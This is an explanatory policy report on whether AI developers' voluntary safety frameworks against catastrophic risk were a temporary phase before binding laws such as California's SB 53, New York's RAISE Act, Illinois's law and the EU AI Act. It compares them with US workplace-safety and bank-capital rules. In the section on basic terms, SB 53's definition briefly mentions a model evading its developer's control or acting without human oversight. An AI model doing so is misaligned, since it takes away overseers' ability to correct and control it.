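# Whether AI developers' lead on catastrophic-risk safeguards was a temporary phase

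## The division of labour and the two explanations of the new laws

From about 2019 to 2024, governments and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) wrote rules about mostly different dangers of the technology. Governments passed binding rules on harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, privacy violations and faked sexual images. Safeguards against catastrophe, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, came mostly from voluntary policies written by the companies that build the most capable systems. Binding rules on catastrophic risk followed between 2024 and 2026 in the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois. Some observers think these rules ended a period in which developers filled a gap until legislators were ready. Others think the rules mostly made compulsory what developers were already doing.

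### Who wrote which rules

US state laws show the governments' side most plainly. Virginia Commonwealth University reviewed state AI bills from 2019 to 2024. Most of the bills that passed either regulated particular uses of AI, set up commissions or study groups, or updated education and training programmes. States enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, up from 99 the year before, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Of these, 67 restricted deepfakes, which are images, video or audio faked with AI. Only California and New York passed laws on the most capable models that year. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted another 109 state AI laws by 1 July 2026. Legislatures were most active on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Trackers define AI laws differently (Brennen counts 159 for 2025,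 compared with MultiState's 144), but they agree on where most of the activity is.

A federal example is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without the subject's consent. Its notice-and-removal duties took effect on 19 May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage*. A platform that receives a valid notice must remove the image, regardless of its own policy.

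Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a policy in September 2023 that promised stricter protections once its models reached certain levels of ability. It activated one set of these protections in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) describes the main component as classifiers, which are filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic chose the trigger, designed the filters and judged when they were good enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds the same pattern across the leading laboratories, which invested more in safety infrastructure than any law required.

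### The basic terms

The working definition of *catastrophic risk* comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A thousand separate injuries to chatbot users would fall outside this definition, because no single incident reaches the threshold.

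Those injuries are examples of *present harm*, which is harm that AI systems already do to people. Other examples are discrimination, privacy violations and sexual deepfakes. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a technical filter, a company procedure or a legal duty.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models. Lawmakers usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. SB 53 sets the line at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Numbers like these, which determine whom a law covers, are called *scope thresholds*.

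A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wanted each policy to name the abilities that would make further development unsafe, the protections needed to contain them, the tests that would give early warning, what the company would do if protections fell behind, and how outsiders could check that the company kept its commitments. The protections required depend on what the model can do. If it could guide a would-be terrorist through making a bioweapon, for example, the developer must first ensure that users cannot get such help and that thieves cannot steal the model. The level of ability that triggers stronger protection is a *capability threshold*. At least twelve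 companies had published or announced frameworks by late 2025, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

### Three senses of producing a safeguard

Saying that developers "produced" the safeguards against catastrophic risk can mean that they invented them, made them binding, or enforce them. Different parties fill these roles for Anthropic's weapons filters. Anthropic invented the filters. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so any filter promised in the framework becomes legally required, even though legislators didn't specify one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that if the company broke the promise, California's Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation.

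So developers lead in inventing safeguards, while the state leads, at least on paper, in enforcing them. The legislature made companies' promises enforceable, but each company chose what to promise. Not all the credit for invention belongs to developers, either. METR, which is not a developer, worked out the idea of the safety framework with several outside contributors, and thanks the researcher Paul Christiano for much of its intellectual content. Companies then adopted it.

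### The temporary-phase view

On the *temporary-phase view*, developers led on catastrophic risk only until legislation caught up. The argument is that a legislature writing detailed rules in 2023 would have been guessing, because basic problems were still open. METR listed them: which tests to run, how often to run them, and which protections each dangerous ability calls for. Developers had the models and could revise a policy in weeks, so they went first. METR described their policies as a testbed for later rules, not a substitute for regulation, and expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers had set for themselves. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, from 2024, likewise calls the company's policy "a prototype" for regulation, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* says companies took the initiative because government regulation had yet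 to catch up. There is a precedent in aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations and those practices later became the basis of federal rules, according to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

The view also gives a reason why the phase should end. A voluntary policy binds only the companies that adopt it, and only for as long as they keep it. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that some of the strongest protections in its earlier policy, including security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers, might be impossible without collective action. If so, no company can provide the most important safeguards for the most dangerous models alone, and the need for governments grows as the models improve. Governments may not meet that need, and Anthropic complained in the same announcement that government action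 had been slow.

### The ratification view

On the *ratification view*, the new laws mostly made developers' existing practices compulsory and left developers to decide the substance of those practices. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the lawmakers and companies involved. The findings at the start of SB 53 state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reaches much the same judgement from outside the industry, but describes these as practices the companies *claim* to follow.

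There is a plausible mechanism behind this. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account by the Anthropic employee who led its latest policy revision, reports that policymakers care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry. Companies that already carry out a practice have shown that it meets this standard, so a bill requiring it is harder to defeat than one requiring a practice nobody has tried.

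The argument is strongest on the content of the duties. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans. The enacted law, in AGORA's copy, likewise requires large developers to describe how they set capability thresholds and apply mitigations, without specifying which thresholds or mitigations would be good enough. The advocacy group ARI objects, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The law's effect therefore depends heavily on the quality of the companies' own documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries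 such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. If a company's document is vague, so is its legal duty, and a company that promises more takes on more legal exposure. Anthropic warned in 2024 that under transparency rules alone, companies could simply declare very weak practices.

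The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it writes. The laws can still be useful under the ratification view, which holds that they have not moved the power to decide how much safety is enough. Anthropic argued in 2025 that without SB 53, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and a law that stops companies from abandoning a practice is useful even if it introduces no new one. The legislature also found existing reports too inconsistent to protect the public, which is a reason to standardise them.

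### What each view leads one to expect

The table sets out what should happen if each view is right. In it, a *risk acceptance criterion* is the rule for how much risk may remain when a developer releases or uses a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), other dangerous industries often state their criteria as numbers, but AI developers' frameworks typically do not.

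| What one can observe | If the temporary-phase view is right | If the ratification view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Developers' policies come first. Once laws exist, new safeguards increasingly begin as legal duties. | Developers' policies come first, and each later legal duty again follows something leading developers already did. |
| Content of the laws | Laws demand things that leading developers did not do before, including minimum standards. | Laws demand documents and reports that leading developers already produced, and companies fill in the standards. |
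| Fate of stricter bills | They fail or shrink at first, but the lost provisions return in later laws. | They shrink until they match existing practice, and the lost provisions stay lost. |
| Developers' conduct afterwards | Companies strengthen their safeguards to meet the law, those furthest behind most of all. | Leading companies change little, and can loosen their own policies without breaking the law. |
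| Enforcement | Officials judge whether safeguards are adequate and penalise companies that fall short. | Officials check whether a company published its documents and followed them. |
| Who sets the limits | Governments come to set capability thresholds and risk acceptance criteria. | Governments set scope thresholds only. Developers keep the other two. |

The content of the laws and the control of the limits separate the two views much better than the order of the dates or a quiet first year of enforcement, because the two columns contradict each other on those points. Both views have policies coming before laws, so the order of the dates cannot decide between them. A quiet first year would also prove little, since officials have few cases to bring under a new law whichever view is right.

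### How both views can be partly true

A law may first copy a practice and later replace it. Karnofsky hoped in 2023 that company policies would serve as a "floor" for regulation if political will proved strong. He now expects that as companies adopt more measures that do not slow them down, more of those measures can become compulsory. In that case, every new law would look like it ratified existing practice when it passed, but the developers' lead on each safeguard would still be temporary.

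The Illinois law shows both processes. It was the third state law of its kind, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, highlight its new requirement that large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. California had dropped yearly audits from its own legislation before passing SB 53, so their return in Illinois fits the temporary-phase view. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards, which fits the ratification view.

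Copying does not necessarily lead to replacement. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of frontier models and their developers each year and advises the legislature on changes. The review can lead to new thresholds for which models and developers the law covers, but SB 53 does not require the department to consider what a safety framework must achieve.

### Two further possibilities

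Developers may have written their policies because they expected regulation. METR's 2023 proposal already cited a California state senator's press release and a speech by a British cabinet minister on responsible scaling, and IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* compared Anthropic's first policy with British government guidance. The White House had obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy appeared. More than half of the twelve or so frameworks date from 2025, after companies had made further pledges at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul. If expected or requested rules prompted the policies, then governments were influencing developers before any statute existed, and the order in which the policies and laws appeared understates governments' role. Karnofsky's account only partly fits this explanation, because it lists contributing to future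 regulation among the original aims, alongside pressing companies to move faster on safety. It is also one participant's recollection and cannot show why a dozen companies acted.

The other possibility is that the split was never sharp. Anthropic worked on election integrity and, with the organisation Thorn, on child safety while it was writing about bioweapons. A study in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies kept their earlier voluntary promises best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as AI-made, and worst on protecting their models from theft. They therefore did better on a present harm than on a basic protection against catastrophe.

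Governments also addressed catastrophic risk. The US government had AI safety requirements until an executive order revoked them in January 2025, so the developers' later lead in the United States arose partly because the government withdrew. Brennen notes that the administration that revoked them has since restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national-security grounds. Rules on present harms have not grown steadily either. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but has since cut it back sharply.

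These cases make the division less clear, but it remains, since the counts of enacted state laws are still lopsided. A broader survey by the MIT AI Risk Repository shows a less distinct split. Across about 1,000 governance documents, the best-covered subjects included the security, robustness, privacy and transparency of AI systems, and security and robustness matter for both present and catastrophic harms. However, most of the documents are US federal ones, many never became law, and a language model classified them.

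## What theory and other industries lead one to expect

Researchers studied how companies' own rules relate to the law long before AI developers wrote safety frameworks. Some of their theories predict that companies will keep control of what the rules require, and one gives conditions under which the state could take over that control. US workplace safety law and international bank capital rules are two cases in which governments built private practice into binding rules.

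### Self-regulation to forestall a law

Companies may restrain themselves so that nobody finds it worthwhile to campaign for a law. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), companies first choose how much to do voluntarily. The public then weighs the extra benefit of a law against the cost of organising and lobbying for it. If people do campaign, companies lobby too, and the government sets a compulsory level of restraint.

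Suppose people could win a law worth 100 to them through a campaign that would cost them 30. If companies voluntarily deliver benefits worth more than 70, the campaign is no longer worthwhile. If the campaign would cost only 10, companies must deliver more than 90 to prevent it. A stronger threat of regulation should therefore produce more voluntary effort. Maxwell and his co-authors tested this on companies' releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat, and found that companies cut their releases as the threat grew.

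This favours the ratification view, because companies stop short of what a law would have demanded. But it also gives governments some of the credit for voluntary safeguards, since companies would have done less without the threat of a law. It does not fully explain what happened in AI. Several frontier-model laws passed anyway, so voluntary policies can at most have softened them. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, which is odd for a company trying to avoid regulation. It may have had a different commercial motive, since a company that already pays for a safety practice gains if its competitors have to pay for it too.

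### Courts that accept existing practice

*The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999), by Lauren Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger, describes how organisations can shape the meaning of a law after it passes. "Endogeneity" here means that the law's content comes partly from the organisations it governs. The paper's example is the internal grievance procedure, which US employees can use to complain of discrimination.

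The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Personnel professionals recommended complaint procedures modelled on the courts and told employers that these would protect them from lawsuits. Employers adopted the procedures, partly to show that they took the law seriously. Judges then began to treat a procedure as evidence of fair treatment, so the procedures did come to protect employers, as the professionals had claimed. In 1998, 34 years after the Act was passed, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure.

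Of these explanations, this one supports the ratification view most strongly, because a common practice becomes the test of compliance without anyone having to show that it reduces the harm. But employers developed grievance procedures in response to a vague statute, whereas AI developers had safety frameworks before the statutes existed. Courts may also have less influence over AI. Employees brought many discrimination cases, but only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalties, so judges may have few occasions to decide what an adequate framework looks like.

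### Laws that make companies plan

A legislature can also leave the substance to companies because it doesn't know enough to write it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish kinds of regulation by the stage of a company's work at which the government steps in:

- *Technology-based* rules tell a company what equipment or methods to use.
- *Performance-based* rules set a result, such as a maximum level of emissions, and let the company decide how to reach it.
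- *Management-based* rules require the company to analyse its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them.

Technology-based rules work best when companies operate in similar ways and their technology is stable. Performance-based rules need results that officials can measure at a reasonable cost. When companies differ or change quickly, and results are hard to measure, neither works well and the case for management-based rules is strongest. Frontier AI fits this description closely, because models change from one release to the next and officials can't directly measure how much a model adds to the chance of a catastrophe.

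US meat and poultry processors have worked under such rules since the Department of Agriculture issued them in 1996. Inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which is a poor way to find bacteria. The 1996 rules require a processor to list the hazards at each stage of production, identify the points where it can control them, and set a limit for each point. It must then monitor those limits, keep records and correct any failure. The processor chooses the limits itself and can start without getting its plan approved.

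These laws differ in how much they require once a plan is written. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but they don't have to follow the plans or show them to the public. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans and follow them. Under the food rules, inspectors can also take samples of the food, and a processor that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules however good its plan is. SB 53 has no equivalent test of the model itself.

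In the short run, this explanation implies the same outcome as the ratification view, but for a different reason. Developers would keep control of the substance even if they had never lobbied, because they know the most about their models. In the long run, it favours the temporary-phase view more. Governments can set required results if researchers learn to measure dangerous abilities reliably, or prescribe specific protections if developers settle on the same ones.

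A planning duty can also change what companies do before either of those things happens. Coglianese and Lazer point out that companies may not look for hazards when they expect the search to cost more than it saves them, and that a compulsory analysis makes them look. But they caution that companies will probably not carry out the expensive parts of their plans unless officials can get them to take the public's interests into account when they plan.

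### US workplace safety rules since 1971

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created a national regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which needed rules for about five million workplaces. For two years from 28 April 1971, Congress let the government adopt existing federal standards and "national consensus standards" without first asking for public comment, according to OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA's citations. Private standards bodies had written the consensus standards, often as voluntary guidance. The purpose, according to the regulation reproduced by FindLaw, was to have standards quickly "with which industries are generally familiar".

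OSHA adopted the standards word for word and all at once, without using the full two years, and they took effect in August 1971. According to the Department of Labor's *George Guenther Administration, 1971-1973*, an official history, large companies were relatively tolerant because they already knew the standards and usually had their own safety programmes. Many small businesses did not, and they objected to inspectors enforcing as law what had been advice. In 1972, members of Congress introduced more than 80 bills to limit OSHA's powers. Congress twice passed an exemption for small employers, which failed only because President Nixon vetoed the spending bills that contained it.

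OSHA cut its rules slowly. Between 1973 and 1975 it dropped several outmoded requirements, including one for "retiring rooms" for women, according to the Department of Labor's *John Stender Administration, 1973-1975*. By early 1977 it had begun revising about a quarter of the consensus safety standards. The big cut came in 1978, seven years after OSHA adopted the rules. Ray Marshall, the Secretary of Labor responsible for the change, reports in *The Labor Department in The Carter Administration* (1981) that OSHA revoked 928 provisions as unneeded or unrelated to safety and health. These provisions made up about 10% of the wording of OSHA's standards. In November 2004 OSHA announced another project to update rules taken from outdated consensus standards, according to ISHN's *OSHA publishes final rule on consensus standards*.

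The 1978 cut was largely political. The Department of Labor's *Eula Bingham Administration, 1977-1981* describes an agency with a reputation for nitpicking, in trouble with Congress, small businesses and the unions. President Carter had heard complaints about it throughout the election campaign. Removing trivial rules won OSHA some goodwill and let it concentrate on serious dangers. The cut supports the temporary-phase view less than one might expect from the removal of 928 provisions, because OSHA mostly deleted privately written provisions that did little for safety and did not replace the 928 with stricter ones.

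OSHA's limits on chemicals in workplace air have lasted much longer. Most are based on values that the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists recommended in 1968. OSHA now acknowledges that many of the limits are outdated and don't protect workers adequately, yet they remain in force more than half a century later. Since 1970, it has issued full standards with new limits for only 16 substances. The Conference is a private scientific association, not an industry group, so this case shows how long borrowed content can last but isn't evidence of how long industry's own content does.

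OSHA tried to replace the old limits in 1989 with a single rule that lowered the limits for 212 chemicals and added limits for 164 more. Both industry and labour groups challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown in enough detail that each new limit would remove a significant risk and would be feasible in every industry that used the chemical. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) traces the first of these requirements to a 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene. The old limits never had to meet such requirements because OSHA had adopted them under the shortcut.

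Business opposition only partly explains the delay, since the US Chamber of Commerce supported updating the limits in 2011. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010, and in one case 19 years. Experts and officials blamed procedural requirements, shifting priorities and a demanding standard of judicial review. Meanwhile, many large companies adopted internal limits to supplement OSHA's. The law caught up with private practice in 1971 but later fell behind it again, which neither view of the AI laws predicts.

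### Bank capital rules since 1996

Bank regulators borrowed methods of measurement from companies rather than a fixed set of rules. A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which national authorities agree on common standards, set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's *risk-weighted assets*. The Committee chose the weights itself, counting an ordinary company loan in full and many government bonds at zero.

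In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a similarly standardised method for losses on trading. Banks objected that their own models were more accurate, and in January 1996 the Committee agreed to let them use those models. In June 2004 it extended the idea to loans under the Basel II agreement, which let banks with approved models estimate how likely each borrower was to default and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would lose.

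The Committee kept important decisions for governments. National supervisors had to approve a bank's models before the bank could use them. The Committee also wrote the formula that turned banks' loan estimates into a capital requirement, and calibrated it so that capital should cover a year's losses with 99.9% probability. In AI safety terms, governments set the risk acceptance criterion and banks supplied the measurements.

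Banks had an incentive to produce low estimates, because a bank that needs less capital can earn its owners a higher return. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the Committee checked how far the models agreed by asking 32 large banking groups to assess the same borrowers. It reported in 2013 that the differences could move some banks' capital ratios by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%.

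In December 2017 the Committee limited how far a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the new floor, total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standardised methods. Suppose those methods put a bank's risk-weighted assets at €100 billion and its own models put them at €60 billion. The floor raises the bank's figure to €72.5 billion, which increases the capital it needs under the 8% minimum from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. The Committee also withdrew the advanced method for loans to large companies and other banks, and stopped banks using their own models for operational risks such as fraud.

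The decision to restrict the banks' models therefore came 13 years after Basel II for loan models and after almost 22 years for trading models. Putting the floor into effect adds more years. The Committee planned to have it fully in place in 2027, then postponed that to 2028 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The European Union began phasing it in at 50% in January 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030. Even then, banks will keep using their models above the floor.

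A crisis made reform urgent, but supervisors also had the means to carry it out. They could ask different banks to assess the same borrowers and compare the results, and they could base a floor on existing standardised methods.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI changes faster than either industry did. Anthropic's safety policy reached its third version less than three years after the first, while an average OSHA standard took more than seven years. A government that copied a developer's protections into law through a process like OSHA's could be enforcing rules for models that nobody uses any more. SB 53 reduces this risk by requiring each developer to follow its own current framework, but it also lets the developer decide how to revise that framework. In this respect the law resembles the bank rules more than the safety standards of 1971.

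Regulators would also have far fewer companies to oversee, since only about a dozen developers have safety frameworks, while OSHA had to cover five million workplaces. Officials could in principle get to know each developer well, as bank supervisors do with large banks. The small businesses that pushed hardest against OSHA's borrowed rules have no close counterpart under SB 53, because its heaviest duties fall on the largest developers. Those are mostly the companies whose practices the law adopted, so they have less reason to object to its requirements.

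Regulators' expertise is probably the most important difference. Bank supervisors had decades of records on loans and defaults, and food inspectors can test meat for bacteria. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes to check a developer's risk estimates against. Supervisors could ask several developers to run the same tests on their models, much as the Basel Committee had banks assess the same borrowers, and learn whether the companies' methods agree. But to set a floor, they would also need a public method of measuring the danger and would have to decide how much of it to accept. The bank precedent suggests that developers will control the substance of safeguards for longer than banks did, unless public bodies develop their own means of testing.

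Two precedents can't show how often governments replace the private rules they adopt. These two are familiar partly because the regulator later changed course, and cases in which the adopted rules stayed in place attract less attention. To estimate a base rate, researchers would have to list laws that adopted industry practice, chosen without regard to what happened next, and count how many had lost that content after, say, ten years. They would also have to define replacement. By 1978 OSHA had revoked 928 provisions but kept about 90% of the text, so its case could be counted either way. Even a good estimate might be a poor guide to AI, because few of the industries on the list would have changed as quickly or had as few companies.

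## The order in which policies and laws appeared, 2019 to 2026

AI laws followed developers' policies quickly by the standards of workplace safety or banking. Anthropic published the first safety framework on 19 September 2023, and EU duties on general-purpose models began to apply less than two years later, on 2 August 2025. The table lists the main policies, laws and official actions on each kind of risk. Some laws appear on the date they passed, some on the date their duties began, and several on both. Companies don't have to comply until the duties begin.

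| Date | Catastrophic risk | Present harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | Texas makes election deepfakes a crime. California lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue. |
| January 2020 | | An Illinois law on AI analysis of job interviews takes effect. |
| April 2021 | | The European Commission proposes the AI Act, aimed mainly at uses such as hiring and policing. |
| July 2023 | The White House announces voluntary commitments from AI companies. | New York City begins enforcing bias audits of hiring software. |
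| August 2023 | | China's rules on generative AI services take effect. |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first safety framework. | |
| October 2023 | A US executive order requires reports on the largest models. | The same order tells agencies to act on discrimination and privacy. |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework. | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. Companies make the Seoul commitments. | Colorado passes a broad law against algorithmic discrimination. |
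| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force. | The Act also covers present harms. |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, an earlier frontier-model bill. | |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 order. | The revocation also ends the order's work on discrimination. |
| February 2025 | | EU bans on practices such as social scoring begin to apply. |
| May 2025 | | President Trump signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act. |
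| August 2025 | EU duties on general-purpose models begin to apply. | |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, the state's frontier-model law. | |
| January 2026 | SB 53 and South Korea's AI law take effect. | South Korea's law also covers uses such as loan decisions. |
| May 2026 | | The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duties begin. Colorado replaces its 2024 law. |
| June 2026 | The US government imposes export controls on an Anthropic model, then lifts them. | |
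| July 2026 | Illinois enacts a frontier-model law. | The EU postpones its high-risk rules. |
| August 2026 | The European Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models. | EU labelling duties for deepfakes begin. |
| December 2026 | | EU bans on AI systems that make sexual images without consent begin to apply. |
| January 2027 | The RAISE Act and the first Illinois duties take effect. | |
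| December 2027 | | EU high-risk rules are due for stand-alone systems. |
| January 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties begin. | |
| August 2028 | | EU high-risk rules are due for AI built into regulated products. |

Governments began passing laws on present harms about four years before any company had a safety framework. Most of the early laws covered only one kind of image or one step in hiring.

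### The lag from first policy to binding law

How long developers were ahead depends on which rule counts as the first binding one. The next table gives their lead in full months, starting from Anthropic's first framework.

| Milestone | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|
| US companies begin reporting under the 2023 executive order (since revoked) | January 2024 | 4 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 22 |
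| SB 53 applies, and California's Attorney General can seek penalties | 1 January 2026 | 27 |
| The European Commission gains enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | 34 |
| RAISE Act takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 39 |
| Illinois's framework and audit duties begin | 1 January 2028 | 51 |

The first binding duty among rules still in force therefore came after 22 months, and the first power to penalise a company came after 27. The EU duties include extra requirements for models that pose what the AI Act calls "systemic risk", which overlaps with catastrophic risk. The Commission could not enforce the duties for their first year. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). The original Act also gave providers of models already on the market in August 2025 another two years to comply.

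Other companies had a shorter lead. OpenAI's framework preceded the EU duties by 19 months and Google DeepMind's by 14. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025. More than half of all frameworks first appeared that year, so most companies that have one were never far ahead of the law, and only a few large laboratories had a long lead.

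The lag also depended on California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The state legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, 11 months after Anthropic's first framework, but Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same senator. On the temporary-phase view, legislators waited because they did not yet know enough to write rules. SB 1047 fits that explanation poorly, because California's legislature thought it knew enough within a year of Anthropic's framework, although Newsom disagreed.

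New York and Illinois gave companies more time to prepare than California did, despite the experience gained since. California's SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a summary by the law firm DWT, so companies have just over a year to prepare. Levi and colleagues report that Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 6 July 2026. Its disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, but large developers have until January 2028 to meet the framework and audit duties, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The 18-month wait could be justified for audits, which are new work for many companies, but it is harder to justify for frameworks, which the same companies must already publish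 in California.

### Early government action on catastrophic risk

The four-month lag in the table comes from President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. The order did not set a minimum level of safety. No publicly known model had passed that threshold of operations at the time, so the order initially applied more to planned models than to existing ones.

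President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and US developers had no comparable duty until SB 53 took effect more than 11 months later. California and New York later used the order's 10^26 threshold to decide which models their laws cover, so that threshold came from a government rather than from developers' frameworks.

In June 2023, three months before Anthropic published its framework, the European Parliament voted to add duties for general-purpose models to the draft AI Act. These would have required companies to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the first international AI safety summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It also set up a public institute to test their models, though the tests depended on the companies' cooperation.

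China had binding rules on generative AI even earlier, from 15 August 2023. Providers of services that are open to the public and could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules deal mainly with political content, discrimination and personal data, so they don't shorten governments' lag on catastrophic risk. But China still imposed checks on chatbots before any company had a safety framework.

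South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers both kinds of risk. Developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computation must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines, so these duties, like the EU's, took effect well before the penalties.

### Whether US states shifted their effort

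MultiState counted 1,208 state AI bills in 2025, up from 634 in 2024. Of the 1,102 it had tracked by October 2025, about a dozen (roughly 1%), in nine states, were on AI safety. By comparison, 320 (29%) were on deepfakes and 33 were broad consumer-protection bills similar to Colorado's. If legislatures were taking over from developers, one might expect them to spend more of their effort on catastrophic risk.

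California and New York enacted two of the dozen safety bills, or about 17%, compared with 12% of all the AI bills introduced that year. One law more or fewer would change the 17% a great deal, but the comparison suggests that catastrophic-risk laws are rare mainly because legislators seldom propose them, not because the bills are unusually likely to fail.

For 2026, the nearest equivalents come from several trackers that count differently:

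- *Deepfakes:* The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, listed 188 bills in 38 states by March. This covers only part of the year, so it doesn't show a fall from 320.
- *Chatbots:* Brennen found more than 100 bills and 14 new laws by 1 July. The Free State Foundation had listed only 22 bills in March, while Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* puts the number close to 100, in 34 states.
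- *Catastrophic risk:* IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from an association of privacy professionals, names six states with new bills: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah.

Only Illinois had turned such a bill into a full frontier-model law by the summer. Connecticut adopted whistleblower protections for developers' employees, but Brennen notes that it left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) also lists a Virginia measure that assigns work on independent verification organisations to a state commission. On these figures, interest in catastrophic risk has spread to more states, including some that Republicans control, but it is still a very small part of what legislatures do, and they have not dropped their earlier subjects.

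Counting bills understates the effect of the few that pass. A deepfake law in one state does little for people in another, so each state has a reason to pass its own. But frontier developers sell the same models nationwide, and DWT argues that the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois have created a national standard in practice. A fourth state would add little by copying them and might reasonably work on other issues.

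Federal pressure also makes the 2026 figures harder to interpret. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened action against state AI laws, but its proposals to override them exempted some subjects, including child safety and data centres. Legislatures were very active on both subjects in 2026, and Brennen thinks the exemptions may have mattered, although both would probably have attracted attention anyway. The number of states that passed AI laws also fell, from 39 by July 2025 to 29 by July 2026, with no clear pattern by party or by the amount of federal broadband money at stake. Some legislatures may therefore have avoided frontier models because of the federal threat, even if they considered the risk serious.

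States retreated most clearly from broad laws against algorithmic discrimination. MultiState had expected these to dominate 2025, but they gained little support, and Colorado postponed its own. In May 2026 Colorado replaced that law with one based mainly on giving people notice. New York's Senate still passed a broad anti-discrimination bill that year and sent it to the Assembly. Legislatures that gave up on discrimination rules did not necessarily turn to catastrophic risk instead, as most of the new activity concerned chatbots, children and particular industries.

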